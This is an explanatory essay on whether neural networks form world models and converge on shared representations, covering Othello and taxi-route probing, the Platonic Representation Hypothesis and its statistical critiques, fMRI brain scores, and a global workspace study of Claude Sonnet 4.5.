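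Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, objected that consciousness might depend on how an agent's components are wired together. Nayebi thinks this is unlikely, because people are all conscious even though their brains are wired differently. But human brains share much of their wiring, so this is weak evidence about machines built quite differently. A commenter on the post called the results impressive but thought they were about computation, not consciousness.

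*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) raises a more basic objection to a similar argument from the good regulator theorem. A thermostat contains a model of room temperature in the relevant sense, and nobody concludes that it is conscious. A proof that regulation requires a model doesn't show that having one is enough for experience. Nayebi replies that a thermostat has no long-term goals, so his theorems don't imply that it must have a world model. That distinguishes thermostats from capable agents, but the objection also applies to more elaborate models.

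### Board positions inside Othello networks

Researchers have also looked for world models in networks that nobody designed to have one. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a small language model on games of Othello, in which two players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip each other's. From lists of moves alone, the model learned to predict legal ones. The researchers then trained a second small network, called a probe, to read the board position from the model's internal activity, and it did so with high accuracy. When they changed that activity to represent a different position, they could get the model to predict moves that were legal in the new position, which showed that it was using the board information to make its predictions.

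A linear probe did poorly at this task, which suggested that the network encoded the board in a complicated way. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the network recorded whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of whether it was black or white. A linear probe could read the board easily in those terms. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert between the two descriptions, but a linear probe can't, because it uses a fixed weighted sum and the colours that correspond to "player" and "opponent" swap after each move.

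In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the test with seven language models, including GPT-2, T5 and LLaMA-2. They reported up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' activity to the board without labelled examples, and found that the models learned very similar features. All seven are transformers, though, so their shared architecture may explain some of this similarity.

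### Good directions from an impossible map

A network can make good predictions without a coherent model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a version of Connect Four with columns 1,000 places high. A program that ignores the board and picks one of the seven columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because the columns are hardly ever full.

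They then trained three transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides between Manhattan's intersections. One learned from shortest routes, one from shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, and one from random walks. All three predicted a legal next turn almost every time, and a linear probe could identify the current intersection from their activations at least 91% of the time.

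Vafa and colleagues also checked whether the networks treated two routes to the same intersection as equivalent when the final destination was the same. In a real city, the way you reached an intersection doesn't change which streets lead onward. In another test, they replaced some of the turns a network had chosen with detours.

| Training routes | Score for treating equivalent routes alike (maximum 1) | Valid trips without detours | With random detours at 1% of turns | At 10% | At 75% |
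|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Altered distances | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The researchers reconstructed a street map from the routes of the random-walk network, which had done best. The map included streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. They also built a map from correct routes with errors added at the same rate. This second map was much closer to the real one, so the network's mistakes were not just occasional slips.

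The random-walk network was trained on about three times as many routes as the second network and thirty times as many as the first. The number of routes alone doesn't explain its advantage, because the second network had ten times as many as the first and did slightly worse. Variety probably matters more. The same pattern appeared in Othello, where a network trained on artificial games passed the new tests and handled unexpected moves, while one trained on championship games did neither. Championship games leave out most of the positions that would show how the rules work, because strong players avoid them.

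These failures are consistent with the theorems. On a street map every transition is certain, so p is 0 or 1 and Richens and colleagues' error bound is zero. An agent that met their conditions would have to contain the exact map, even if its failure rate were high. The taxi networks don't meet the conditions, since detours make some of them fail completely. They learned to continue typical routes, which requires much less than reaching any destination from anywhere.

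In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and others trained a transformer on the orbits of planets, which it learned to predict very accurately. They then gave it a small amount of new data and studied how it extrapolated, on the principle that a network's guesses beyond the data reveal its assumptions. A network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should readily learn to predict the force on a planet, but the forces this one predicted fitted a nonsensical law. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that the law of gravity failed to emerge even with 20 billion tokens of training data, and looks for the explanation in the network's inductive biases, the kinds of solution its design favours.

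Kepler described the planets' orbits geometrically before Newton explained them by gravity. A network that predicts where each planet will be next has a world model in Richens and colleagues' sense, because they require only accurate transition probabilities. It can still lack the law of gravity, which would let it apply what it has learned to a new problem.

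## Whether large models come to represent the world in the same way

Two networks can predict the same events equally well and still encode them differently. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) argues that such differences shrink as networks improve, and that networks with different data and objectives are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows that objects cast on a wall. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are shadows of the same world, and large networks are supposedly learning to represent that world.

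The boldest part of the claim is about models trained on different kinds of data. Some language models are trained only on text, and some image networks only on images. If both kinds encode dogs, cars and mountains in similar ways, the similarity can't come from shared training data.

### Counting shared neighbours

Huh and colleagues compare networks by looking at which inputs each one treats as similar. Two inputs are close together in a network if they cause similar patterns of activity. For each input, they list its k nearest neighbours in each network and count how many are on both lists. The score is the average share of neighbours in common, from 0 to 1. To compare an image network with a language model, they give pictures to the first and the pictures' captions to the second.

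Suppose an image network groups six objects by how they look, a language model groups them by what they are, and k is 2.

| Object | Nearest two in the image network | Nearest two in the language model | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | Basketball, tennis ball | Lemon, banana | 0 |
| Lemon | Tennis ball, banana | Orange, banana | 1 |
| Banana | Lemon, hockey stick | Orange, lemon | 1 |
| Basketball | Orange, tennis ball | Tennis ball, hockey stick | 1 |
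| Tennis ball | Lemon, orange | Basketball, hockey stick | 0 |
| Hockey stick | Banana, lemon | Basketball, tennis ball | 0 |

The networks share 3 of 12 neighbours, so the score is 0.25. This is below chance, because two unrelated networks score k/(n − 1) on average when k neighbours are compared for each of n items, which is 2/5 = 0.4 here.

The first test compared 78 image networks on 1,000 photographs, measuring how much the 10 nearest neighbors of each photograph overlapped between networks. Huh and colleagues sorted the networks by how many of 19 standard image tasks they could do well. The most capable networks resembled each other more than the weak ones did. However, 61 of the 78 were fairly small networks of two designs, and many of those had learned from artificial images. If the weak networks were mostly from this group, unusual training data may explain some of the differences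 among them.

The second test compared image networks with language models from three families (BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA), using pictures and captions from Wikipedia. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more it resembled the image networks. But with DINOv2, an image network trained without labels or captions, the scores reached only about 0.16, which means the best pairs of models shared only about 1.6 of every ten neighbours. That is still far too many to be luck, because unrelated models would share about 0.1 (the chance baseline for 1,024 pictures and k = 10 is 10/1,023, or about 0.01).

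CLIP, which was trained to match pictures to captions, scored higher than the other image networks, and its score fell after further training on image classification. Language models that more closely resembled DINOv2 did better on tests of common sense and school mathematics.

### Three reasons to expect convergence

Huh and colleagues propose three causes of this convergence. One is that large models have to do many tasks. Each task rules out some representations, so a model that does them all must use one of the few that remain. Predicting the next word of text from the whole internet is effectively many tasks at once. This is close to Cao and Yamins's argument about hard tasks.

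Another explanation is capacity. If there is a single best representation, two small networks may be unable to express it and may learn different approximations, while two large networks could both learn it. But this explanation assumes that a single best representation exists, which is part of what the hypothesis is meant to establish.

The third cause is a preference for simplicity. A large network could fit its data in a vast number of ways, but training tends to find simple ones. Engineers encourage this with methods such as weight decay, which penalises large weights, but it happens even without such methods. Minsky gave a similar explanation for why searches find the same ideas.

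To show what models might be converging on, Huh and colleagues analysed an idealised learner that has to tell whether two observations occurred close together in time. Its best solution gives observations a and b the similarity

log(P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))) + a constant

where P(a, b) is the probability of observing both together. If dogs and leads each turn up in 10% of observations, they would turn up together in 1% by chance. If they actually do so in 4%, the first term is log 4, or 1.39. Now suppose that a camera and a writer each record every event in their own code, with exactly one record for each event. The probabilities are then the same for pictures as for sentences, so both learners arrive at the same similarities.

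Real captions leave out most of what a picture shows, and many sentences describe things that nobody can photograph. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that different senses may carry different information, since touch can convey shape but not colour. But they found one case that fits their analysis well. They arranged colours by how often they occur near each other in small photographs, and again by how language models represent them. Both arrangements roughly matched how similar the colours look to people.

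Others object to the inference that models agree because they represent reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different models' representations match, but calls the Platonic explanation unmotivated, partly because it leaves unclear what a network's knowledge of reality would consist of. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some of the agreement may come from spurious correlations. Two networks like the one that predicted the planets' orbits without learning the law of gravity could agree perfectly and both be wrong about the forces.

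### Translating without a dictionary

Search engines often use models that turn each passage of text into an embedding. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Rishi Jha and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to translate one such model's embeddings into another's without having both models' embeddings for any passage.

Embeddings from one model can be translated into another's if the two sets have the same overall shape. If one map shows three unnamed towns 3, 4 and 5 centimetres apart, and another shows three towns 6, 8 and 10 centimetres apart, there is only one way to match them. Jha and colleagues trained networks to convert each model's embeddings into a common form and then into the other model's form. They trained another network to distinguish these translations from genuine embeddings, and trained the translators to make this as hard as possible. They also trained them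 so that translating an embedding there and back restored the original.

The translations came close to the embeddings that the second model would have produced, even when the two models had different architectures and training data. Embeddings therefore aren't a safe way to hide a text. Someone who steals a database of them may be able to translate them into the embeddings of a model they know and work out what the documents were about.

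Successful translation between models' representations without matched examples is better evidence of shared overall structure than a count of neighbours, because the translator has little besides that structure to use. But the evidence comes mainly from text models, which learn from similar kinds of writing. The translators are also flexible enough to change the distances between points, so they could succeed even if those distances originally differed between models.

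### Scores that rise with size alone

Besides shared neighbours, researchers often use centered kernel alignment (CKA). It computes the similarity between every pair of inputs in each network, then measures how well the two sets of similarities correspond. CKA is a global measure because it includes pairs of very different inputs, while shared neighbours are a local one.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger networks get higher scores on similarity measures such as CKA even if they have nothing in common. One reason is their width (the number of units in a layer). CKA adds up squared relationships between the dimensions of the two networks, and because squares are never negative, chance relationships add up instead of cancelling out. If two layers with 1,000 independent random dimensions each are compared on 1,001 inputs,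 there are a million pairs of dimensions. The squared chance relationship of each pair averages 1/1,000, so the total is about 1,000 instead of zero. After scaling, the chance baseline of CKA is of order d/n for d dimensions and n inputs. In the comparisons between images and text, d/n ranged from 0.19 to 8, so the baseline was often substantial. The baseline for shared neighbours, k/(n − 1), doesn't depend on width.

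The other reason is depth. Researchers usually don't know which layers of two networks correspond, so they compare every pair and report the best match. A language model with 32 layers and an image network with 24 give 768 pairs. If each pair had an independent 1% chance of reaching some high score by luck, at least one almost certainly would. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real effect is smaller, but it still grows with the number of layers.

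To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to the pictures. They then repeat the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers. After doing this many times, they take as a threshold τ the score that only about 5% of shuffled comparisons exceed. The corrected score is

(observed score − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if the observed score is below the threshold. Suppose a small pair of models scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25, and a large pair scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40. The corrected scores are 0.20 and 0.17, so the apparent rise becomes a slight fall.

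Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of image and language models like those in the original study. It reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and they saw no systematic increase with size. Other global measures also lost their trends, but the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. As capability increased, the models' representations became more similar in which pictures were neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were.

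Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker claim, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. This is compatible with the measurements that Huh and colleagues relied on, which were mostly of neighbours. Huh and colleagues had first tried CKA and found only a very weak trend. They justified switching to neighbours by saying that the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. This is reasonable for many purposes, but it means that their main evidence was narrower than a claim about a shared model of reality.

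### Does the correction remove too much?

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, replied in October that the correction can itself remove a trend. Their argument starts from the exact chance baseline of CKA for shuffled inputs:

√(D₁ × D₂) / (n − 1)

D₁ and D₂ are the numbers of effective dimensions in the two layers. A layer has few effective dimensions if most of its activity varies along a few directions. With 1,024 inputs, the baseline is 0.10 for two layers with 100 effective dimensions each, and 0.39 for two with 400.

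When researchers correct the best score over all layers, the pair of layers with the highest baseline determines the threshold, and that may not be the best-matching pair. Suppose the best-matching pair scores 0.50 and has a baseline of 0.10, while another pair has a baseline of 0.39. The corrected score is 0.18 with a threshold of 0.39, but it would be 0.44 with the best-matching pair's own baseline. If the highest baseline in a family of models grows faster than the best score, the corrected score can fall even though the best score rises.

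The trends in the next table measure how consistently CKA rises with model size, from −1 if it always falls to 1 if it always rises.

| Family of language models | Trend before correction | Trend after correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In the first three families, the highest baseline grew at least as fast as the score. In Pythia the score grew faster, so the trend remained after correction. When Shi and colleagues compared only the middle layers or only the last ones, instead of searching for the best layers, the corrected trend kept its sign in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

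Their evidence also has weaknesses. They tested only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, and three sizes come out in perfect order by chance one time in six. They also predicted that correcting each pair of layers separately before choosing the best pair would preserve the LLaMA-1 trend, but the correction reversed it.

Even the trend in shared neighbours, which survives the correction for chance, can depend on a technical choice unrelated to how capable a model is. Before comparing activity, researchers have to put it on a common scale, and Huh and colleagues also limited extreme values. With their method, both CKA and shared neighbours rose with size in the middle layers of BLOOMZ. When Shi and colleagues used a simpler method, both trends reversed almost completely.

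### Which structure the models share

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) argues that the contrast between local and global measures mixes up two questions. Measures of shared neighbours are local and ignore exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. If models match on shared neighbours but not on CKA, they could disagree about the overall arrangement or only about the numbers.

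To separate the two, You and colleagues needed a global measure that ignores distances. They used the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs, and counted how many links two models' trees shared. After correction for chance, this number generally rose with the models' capability, as did the number of shared neighbours. They then required the lengths of the shared links to match as well. As they tightened this requirement, agreement weakened and rose less with capability, both locally and globally. They concluded that models converge on which things are related, far beyond immediate neighbours, but much less on the distances between them.

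The first half of that conclusion is doubtful, because a minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of the links that image and language models shared, so counting shared links mostly repeats the count of shared neighbours. The other links, which join separate clusters, matched more often than chance in nearly all pairs of models, but Shi and colleagues couldn't establish that they match better in larger models.

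They also tested whether the models put all the distances in the same order but stretch them differently, for example by using different scales for near and far things. Allowing for any such stretching explained only about 0.1% more of the difference between the models. The models therefore differ in which things they place further apart, as well as in how much further.

Even the agreement on neighbours is rather coarse. According to Shi and colleagues, Koepke and others found in 2026 that it collapses when the number of pictures grows but k, the number of neighbours compared, stays the same. In Shi and colleagues' own test, with k = 10, the typical score for an image network and a language model fell from 0.091 with 256 pictures to 0.0085 with 16,384. The nearest neighbours of a dog may be any animals in the smaller set, but in the larger one they are probably all dogs, and their order depends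 on details such as posture or background that a caption may not mention.

The score falls, but the chance baseline falls even faster, from 0.039 to 0.0006, so relative to chance the score rises from about 2 times to about 14 times. When k grew in proportion to the number of pictures, the score stayed roughly stable. The models therefore appear to place a picture and its caption in roughly the same region but disagree on the exact position within it.

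### Untrained language models

*Zoom In* and similar work assume that networks become alike because they learn the same things. Comparing untrained models is one way to check this, as it is with image networks.

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave 800 reasoning problems to language models from eight families and used CKA to measure how similar the models' internal representations were. The average score was 0.612 between trained models and 0.864 between untrained ones. They conclude that much of the similarity comes from the architecture rather than from learning. At the least, a CKA score of 0.6 can't show that training has led two models to the same solution, since untrained models can score higher.

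Despite this result, trained models may still share more than their architecture. Untrained networks may pass on simple properties of their input, such as the length of a text, and score highly because there is little else in their activity. Training could replace these properties with richer ones that the models only partly share. Something similar happens in image networks, where Chen and Bonner found that untrained ones mostly shared coarse differences in brightness. The CKA score expected by chance may also differ between trained and untrained models, because it depends on their effective number of dimensions.

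The measured similarity also depends on which layers and problems researchers compare. Usama and Chang divided each model at the layer where its activity first revealed whether its answer would be correct. The average similarity between trained models was 0.875 up to that point but only 0.274 beyond it. So the models seem to process a problem in similar ways at first but diverge as they produce an answer.

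The models were also more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on those that most got right (0.830). If models become alike by representing the world correctly, they should be more alike on the problems they get right. Mathematics was an exception, with a similarity of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that few methods give the right answer in arithmetic, while a question about science or common sense can be answered in many ways. They proposed this after seeing the results, and the studies of modular addition show that networks can differ in arithmetic too.

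In a last test, the researchers examined whether the shared information affects what the models do. They trained a simple classifier to predict from one model's activity whether that model's answer was right. On other models, the classifier was 66% accurate, compared with 63% for always guessing the more common outcome. When the researchers removed the relevant activity, no more than 5.5% of the answers changed. Two models can therefore contain the same information without either using it much.

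### Shared data, shared designs and shared habits

The untrained control is a weaker objection to the comparison between images and text. In that comparison, scores rose with capability within families of language models that share a basic architecture, so architecture alone can't explain the rise. But it may still contribute to the level of agreement, because all the models compared were transformers.

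Language models may resemble each other simply because they learn from much the same websites. Usama and Chang cite work by Li and colleagues from 2025 as evidence that overlap in data and tasks causes models to converge. A model trained only on text and one trained only on images have no files in common, but people produced both collections, and they mostly write about and photograph the same things, the ones that interest them. Agreement between such models might therefore reflect human attention as much as the structure of the world, and we can't tell which by comparing the models on captioned pictures from Wikipedia.

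Common training choices can also make models alike, as Shi and colleagues show with a very simple network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then reconstructs the input from them. If one of these numbers is doubled and the weight applied to it is halved, the output stays the same, but the distances between the compressed inputs change. The task therefore leaves the distances undetermined, however much data there is. When the researchers trained the network by plain gradient descent from different random starting points, none of 48 pairs of runs met their standard for agreement on either distances or neighbours at any finite sample size. With weight decay and enough data, the runs agreed reliably. Someone who studied only networks trained with weight decay, a routine setting, might mistake the solution it selects for the only one.

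Larger networks only partly followed this pattern. In image classifiers trained on 250,000 pictures, all 96 pairs of runs agreed on neighbours even without weight decay, contrary to Shi and colleagues' prediction. Distances depended more on the training method. This fits the results for large models, where agreement on neighbours is also easier to find than agreement on distances.

Shi and colleagues also measured how quickly agreement on neighbours between pairs of models with varying amounts in common falls as the number of pictures or captions grows. Their figures for k = 10 work out as follows.

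| Pair of models | Typical fall in the score when the number of inputs doubles |
|---|---|
| The same language model trained from two random seeds | 1% |
| Two image networks | 14% |
| An image network and a language model | 33% |
| Unrelated models | 50% |

The first pair has the same architecture, training data and kind of input, and its agreement extends to fine details. Image networks and language models agree mostly on broader groupings. This suggests that learning about the same world is enough to produce some coarse agreement, and that finer agreement depends on more specific things the models share. The comparison can't show which of these matters most, because they change together from one row to the next. To find out, researchers would have to train models with different architectures on data that doesn't overlap, changing one condition at a time.

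## Language models compared with the human brain

Nearly all the language models in the last section were transformers trained on similar text, so their shared design may account for much of their similarity. The human brain has a very different design, so similarities between it and a language model would be better evidence of convergence.

Researchers have claimed two resemblances between language models and the human brain. The first is that activity inside a language model predicts a person's brain activity when both process the same text. The second, claimed in July 2026, is that a language model has developed something like a global workspace, a small shared store that some neuroscientists think is the basis of conscious thought.

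### Predicting a brain scan from a language model

In a typical experiment, a person reads or listens to a story in a scanner. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen in thousands of small cubes of brain tissue, called voxels. Researchers give the language model the same story and, as with image networks, fit a linear map, here from the activity in one of the model's layers to each voxel:

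predicted signal at time t = sum of wᵢ,d × xᵢ(t − d)

Here xᵢ is the activity of the model's unit i, d is a delay, and w are the weights that the researchers fit. The delays are necessary because blood oxygen changes seconds after the neurons fire. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025), a review of 25 fMRI studies, gives 2 to 8 seconds as an example. The brain score is the correlation between predicted and measured signals in recordings not used for fitting. Of the 25 studies, 22 used this general method.

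Such a map is very flexible. For a layer with 1,600 units and four delays, it has 6,400 weights for each voxel, while an hour of scanning with one measurement every two seconds gives only 1,800 measurements. With that many weights, the map could fit the recordings perfectly even from random activity, so it can only be judged by how well it predicts new recordings.

Schrimpf and colleagues made brain scores prominent in 2021 by comparing many language models. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to be better at predicting brain activity. This suggested that the brain might also process language by predicting what comes next.

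### High scores from simple features

Feghhi et al. and Hadidi et al. have argued that much of the score can have less interesting causes. One is how researchers split the recordings into fitting and test data. The fMRI signal changes slowly, so measurements taken close together are similar. Suppose each measurement has a correlation of 0.9 with the one before it. If the test measurements are scattered among those used for fitting, a program with no information about language can score 0.9 by copying each test value from its neighbour. A language model's activity also changes gradually over a passage, so a linear map can exploit the same similarity between neighbouring measurements. Holding out whole passages or stories for testing largely prevents this.

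Sentence length and position can also raise the score. A long sentence gives the brain more to process than a short one, and the third sentence of a passage has more context than the first. A language model's activity reflects both properties, so it can predict part of the brain's response without matching how the brain handles grammar or meaning.

To deal with this, researchers can first predict the brain signal from the simple features, then check whether the language model explains any of the remaining variation. If the simple features explain 20% of the variation and adding the model raises this to 26%, the model contributes 6 percentage points, even if it would have explained 25% on its own.

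Studies that made similar corrections still found some match between language models and the brain. According to López-Cardona and colleagues, Oota and others showed that specific linguistic properties contribute to the match. Merlin and Toneva controlled for information about single words and for how well the model predicts the next word, and some of the match remained in the brain's language regions. So the similarity isn't entirely an artefact, but an uncorrected brain score can greatly exaggerate it.

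### Sentences on which models agree

Hosseini and colleagues looked for a solution that language models and brains share by comparing how several models represent the same sentences. They found that the models predicted brain responses better for sentences whose representations were similar across models than for sentences whose representations differed.

Part of this is a matter of arithmetic. If the predictions of two models have a correlation of r with each other, they can't both have a correlation with the brain above

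√((1 + r)/2)

This limit is 0.71 if r is 0, and 0.97 if r is 0.9. Disagreement between models therefore limits their average score, regardless of the brain's responses. But agreement only raises the limit, and models that all agree could still predict the brain's responses poorly. The result is informative because it shows that the models' predictions tend to be accurate when they agree.

Chen and Bonner found a similar pattern in image networks, where the dimensions that many networks share also matched the brain best. Researchers still dispute what this implies about the features that models don't share. The 2025 Cognitive Computational Neuroscience conference (CCN) held a session on whether such features are necessarily unlike the brain's.

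### Whether larger models fit better

If language models and brains are converging on the same representation, larger and better models should predict the brain more accurately. López-Cardona and colleagues tested this prediction against their 25 studies, published between 2023 and 2025.

Antonello et al. found that brain scores rise with the logarithm of model size, so each tenfold increase in the number of weights adds about the same amount. Scores were also higher for models that were trained on more data or did better on language tasks, but widening the layers without improving performance could lower them. Lei et al. and Gao et al. also found that larger models fit brain data better.

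Lin and colleagues suspected that larger models had an advantage because their layers are usually wider, which gives the linear map more inputs. They compared each trained model with an untrained one of the same architecture and width, and measured only the improvement from training. By this measure, the advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed.

In a separate study, Hosseini and colleagues found that a model trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child to encounter, predicted brain activity almost as well as models trained on billions. Further training improved its next-word predictions but not its predictions of brain activity.

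The results for training on many kinds of task are mixed too. Aw and colleagues reported that models trained to follow instructions scored 6% higher on average, but Gao and colleagues found no significant benefit when they compared models of the same size.

López-Cardona and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports the prediction about larger models, though they acknowledge that size and next-word accuracy don't fully explain the match. Their conclusion seems too generous, because the trend disappeared when Lin and colleagues controlled for the most obvious alternative explanation. The 25 studies also provide less evidence than 25 independent studies would, because many reuse the same recordings. Five of them used the same data set, by Pereira and colleagues.

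### The global workspace theory

Brain scores compare patterns of activity in a language model and a brain, but they don't show what either system does with those patterns. The second claim is about how a system organises its information.

People can describe some of what goes on in their brains and use it in deliberate reasoning, but they never notice most of it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the examples of constant adjustments to posture and breathing. To explain this difference, the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988 that the brain has many specialised processors that work unconsciously and in parallel. In his theory, information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace, which broadcasts it to all the processors. A person can then report it, keep it in mind or apply it to an unfamiliar task.

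Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed a version of global workspace theory based on neurons with long fibres that connect distant parts of the cortex. Their workspace holds very little at a time, so contents compete to get in. A stimulus that is too weak causes local activity that soon dies away. After about 250 milliseconds, a stimulus that gets in causes a sudden, widespread and self-sustaining burst of activity, which they call ignition. At the threshold, the same stimulus sometimes causes ignition and sometimes doesn't, with few responses in between.

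Not all neuroscientists accept the theory. It may correctly explain which information people can report and reason with, but neuroscientists disagree about whether conscious experience involves anything more.

### Finding the words a model could say

Transformers have no obvious place for a workspace, and nobody trains them to have one. Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic nevertheless looked for one in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 and reported the results in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They began with the property that is easiest to define for a language model, the ability to put something into words.

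Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in one layer's activity affects the activity of the final layer, both at the current token and at all later ones. They average this over a thousand prompts:

J = average of ∂(final activity) / ∂(activity in this layer)

Combining J with the weights that turn final activity into words gives a direction of activity for each token in the vocabulary. Activity in that direction makes the model more likely, on average, to produce the token at some point. Averaging over prompts separates a general tendency to produce a word from effects specific to one context. A direction that raises the score of "spider" by 2 in every prompt has an average effect of 2, while one that does so in only one prompt in a thousand has an average effect of 0.002.

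Only about 25 of these directions are typically active at once. The J-space, as the researchers call it, is the set of patterns that a few of these directions can form together. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in a layer's activity.

The researchers defined the J-space by what the model can report, so it is no surprise that the model can report its contents. They wanted to know whether this small part of the model's activity also has the other functions that a workspace should have according to the theory.

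### Replacing a spider with an ant

The researchers asked the model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The direction for "spider" became active in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced that direction with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, replacing the direction produced the answer that matched the new one 70% of the time.

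Other activity might have represented the spider just as well, so the researchers also identified the hidden concepts without the lens. They then split each concept's pattern of activity into the part inside the J-space and the rest. The J-space part was only about 10% to 15% of the variation, but swapping it for another concept's changed the answer to match in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the rest did so in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers kept the new concept from entering the J-space. This control is the paper's best evidence that the J-space has a special role in reasoning.

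A workspace should also make the same information available for many purposes. Exchanging "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But in 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, such exchanges worked only 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for number words, perhaps because the lens doesn't capture how the model represents small numbers.

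The theory also holds that routine processing doesn't need the workspace. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its workspace. The model then identified the passage as French and gave "Bonjour" as its word for "hello", but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked.

Finally, the researchers removed the ten most active directions at every position, except those for words the model was about to output. At the strongest setting, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while performance on multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment judgements hardly changed. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell less when the model wrote out its steps, presumably because it could then read intermediate results from its own output.

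It is less clear what the division between flexible and automatic tasks explains. Gurnee and colleagues can't predict which tasks will need the J-space, and they suggest that automatic tasks in language models could be defined as those that don't need it. The claim that automatic tasks don't need the J-space would then be true by definition, whatever the experiments found.

### Which features of a workspace appeared

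| Feature of the brain's workspace, according to the theory | What the researchers found in the model |
|---|---|
| Limited capacity | About 25 active directions, but room for only about six unrelated words from a list |
| Broadcast to many processes | The next layer amplifies J-space directions up to ten times as much as random ones, and some attention heads mainly pass on J-space contents |
| Ignition | A sharp switch between two interpretations of an ambiguous word, but no proof of the competition seen in brains |
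| Separate specialised processors | Not shown |
| Activity that sustains itself through loops | Absent within a single pass through the layers |
| Neurons with a special anatomy | None, because the J-space uses the same units as everything else |

The ignition test used blends of two country names as input. In the early layers, activity changed gradually with the proportions of the blend. From about a third of the way through the network, it stayed close to the pattern for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them.

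To test broadcasting, researchers switched off the 1% of attention heads that best relayed J-space contents. They then repeated an earlier experiment in which they added a concept to the model's activity and asked whether it noticed an implanted thought. The model named the concept in 54% of trials with those heads working and in 9% with them switched off. Switching off random heads in the same layers did not cause a similar drop.

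The missing loops may matter less than they seem to. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) suggest that successive layers can partly substitute for a loop, and that each word the model writes becomes input for the next. They describe several close similarities to their theory but warn that the model has no body and no lasting memory of events. They think the workspace may be a "universal computational solution" that brains and machines both reach when they have to chain steps of reasoning and reuse the results.

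This is the clearest statement of convergence by neuroscientists in the debate, but the two have a stake in the theory, which is partly theirs. Anthropic invited the commentary, and the researchers added some experiments to the paper in response to the neuroscientists' questions.

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes a cautious text by Patrick Butlin and three colleagues, who study possible consciousness in AI. They distinguish three claims. The weakest is that some representations are available for report and reasoning, and they find the evidence for it strong. A stronger claim is that these representations form a single stream with shared mechanisms, for which they see only suggestive evidence. The strongest is that this stream connects specialised processors, as the workspace does in global workspace theory, but nobody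 has shown that the model has such processors.

Butlin and colleagues also question the evidence for broadcasting. The lens selects directions for their influence on later output, so the fact that these directions influence many parts of the network may be only weak evidence of it. Butlin and colleagues remain highly uncertain about whether language models have experiences, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on the question.

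The same collection includes a commentary by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. According to Anthropic, he independently replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights, so those results are probably not unique to Claude.

The case for convergence is therefore strongest for a broad description of what the two systems do. In both, a small part of the activity carries information that many later steps can use. The model's wiring differs from the brain's, and whether their algorithms match is uncertain because much of the theory concerns competition and loops.

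### Learning from human writing

Both resemblances could also arise because language models learn from text that human brains produced. Shared ancestry can similarly explain why two species resemble each other.

People's writing reflects what interests them, which ideas they connect, and how much they can keep in mind while reading a sentence. A model that learns to predict this writing has to pick up these patterns. Its activity may predict a reader's brain activity because it has learned some habits of human brains from the text, even if a very different system could process language equally well.

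Training on human text could also explain why a language model has something like a workspace. People write down their reasoning step by step and describe what they are thinking about. If the workspace theory is right, such writing largely records what has been in human workspaces. A model needs the same kind of information at the same points to continue this writing well, so training on it could favour a similar organisation. But text doesn't show how a brain is wired, so the model still had to find its own way of making the information available. A shared store would be useful for that in any case, because one part of the network can write a result once and many others can read it.

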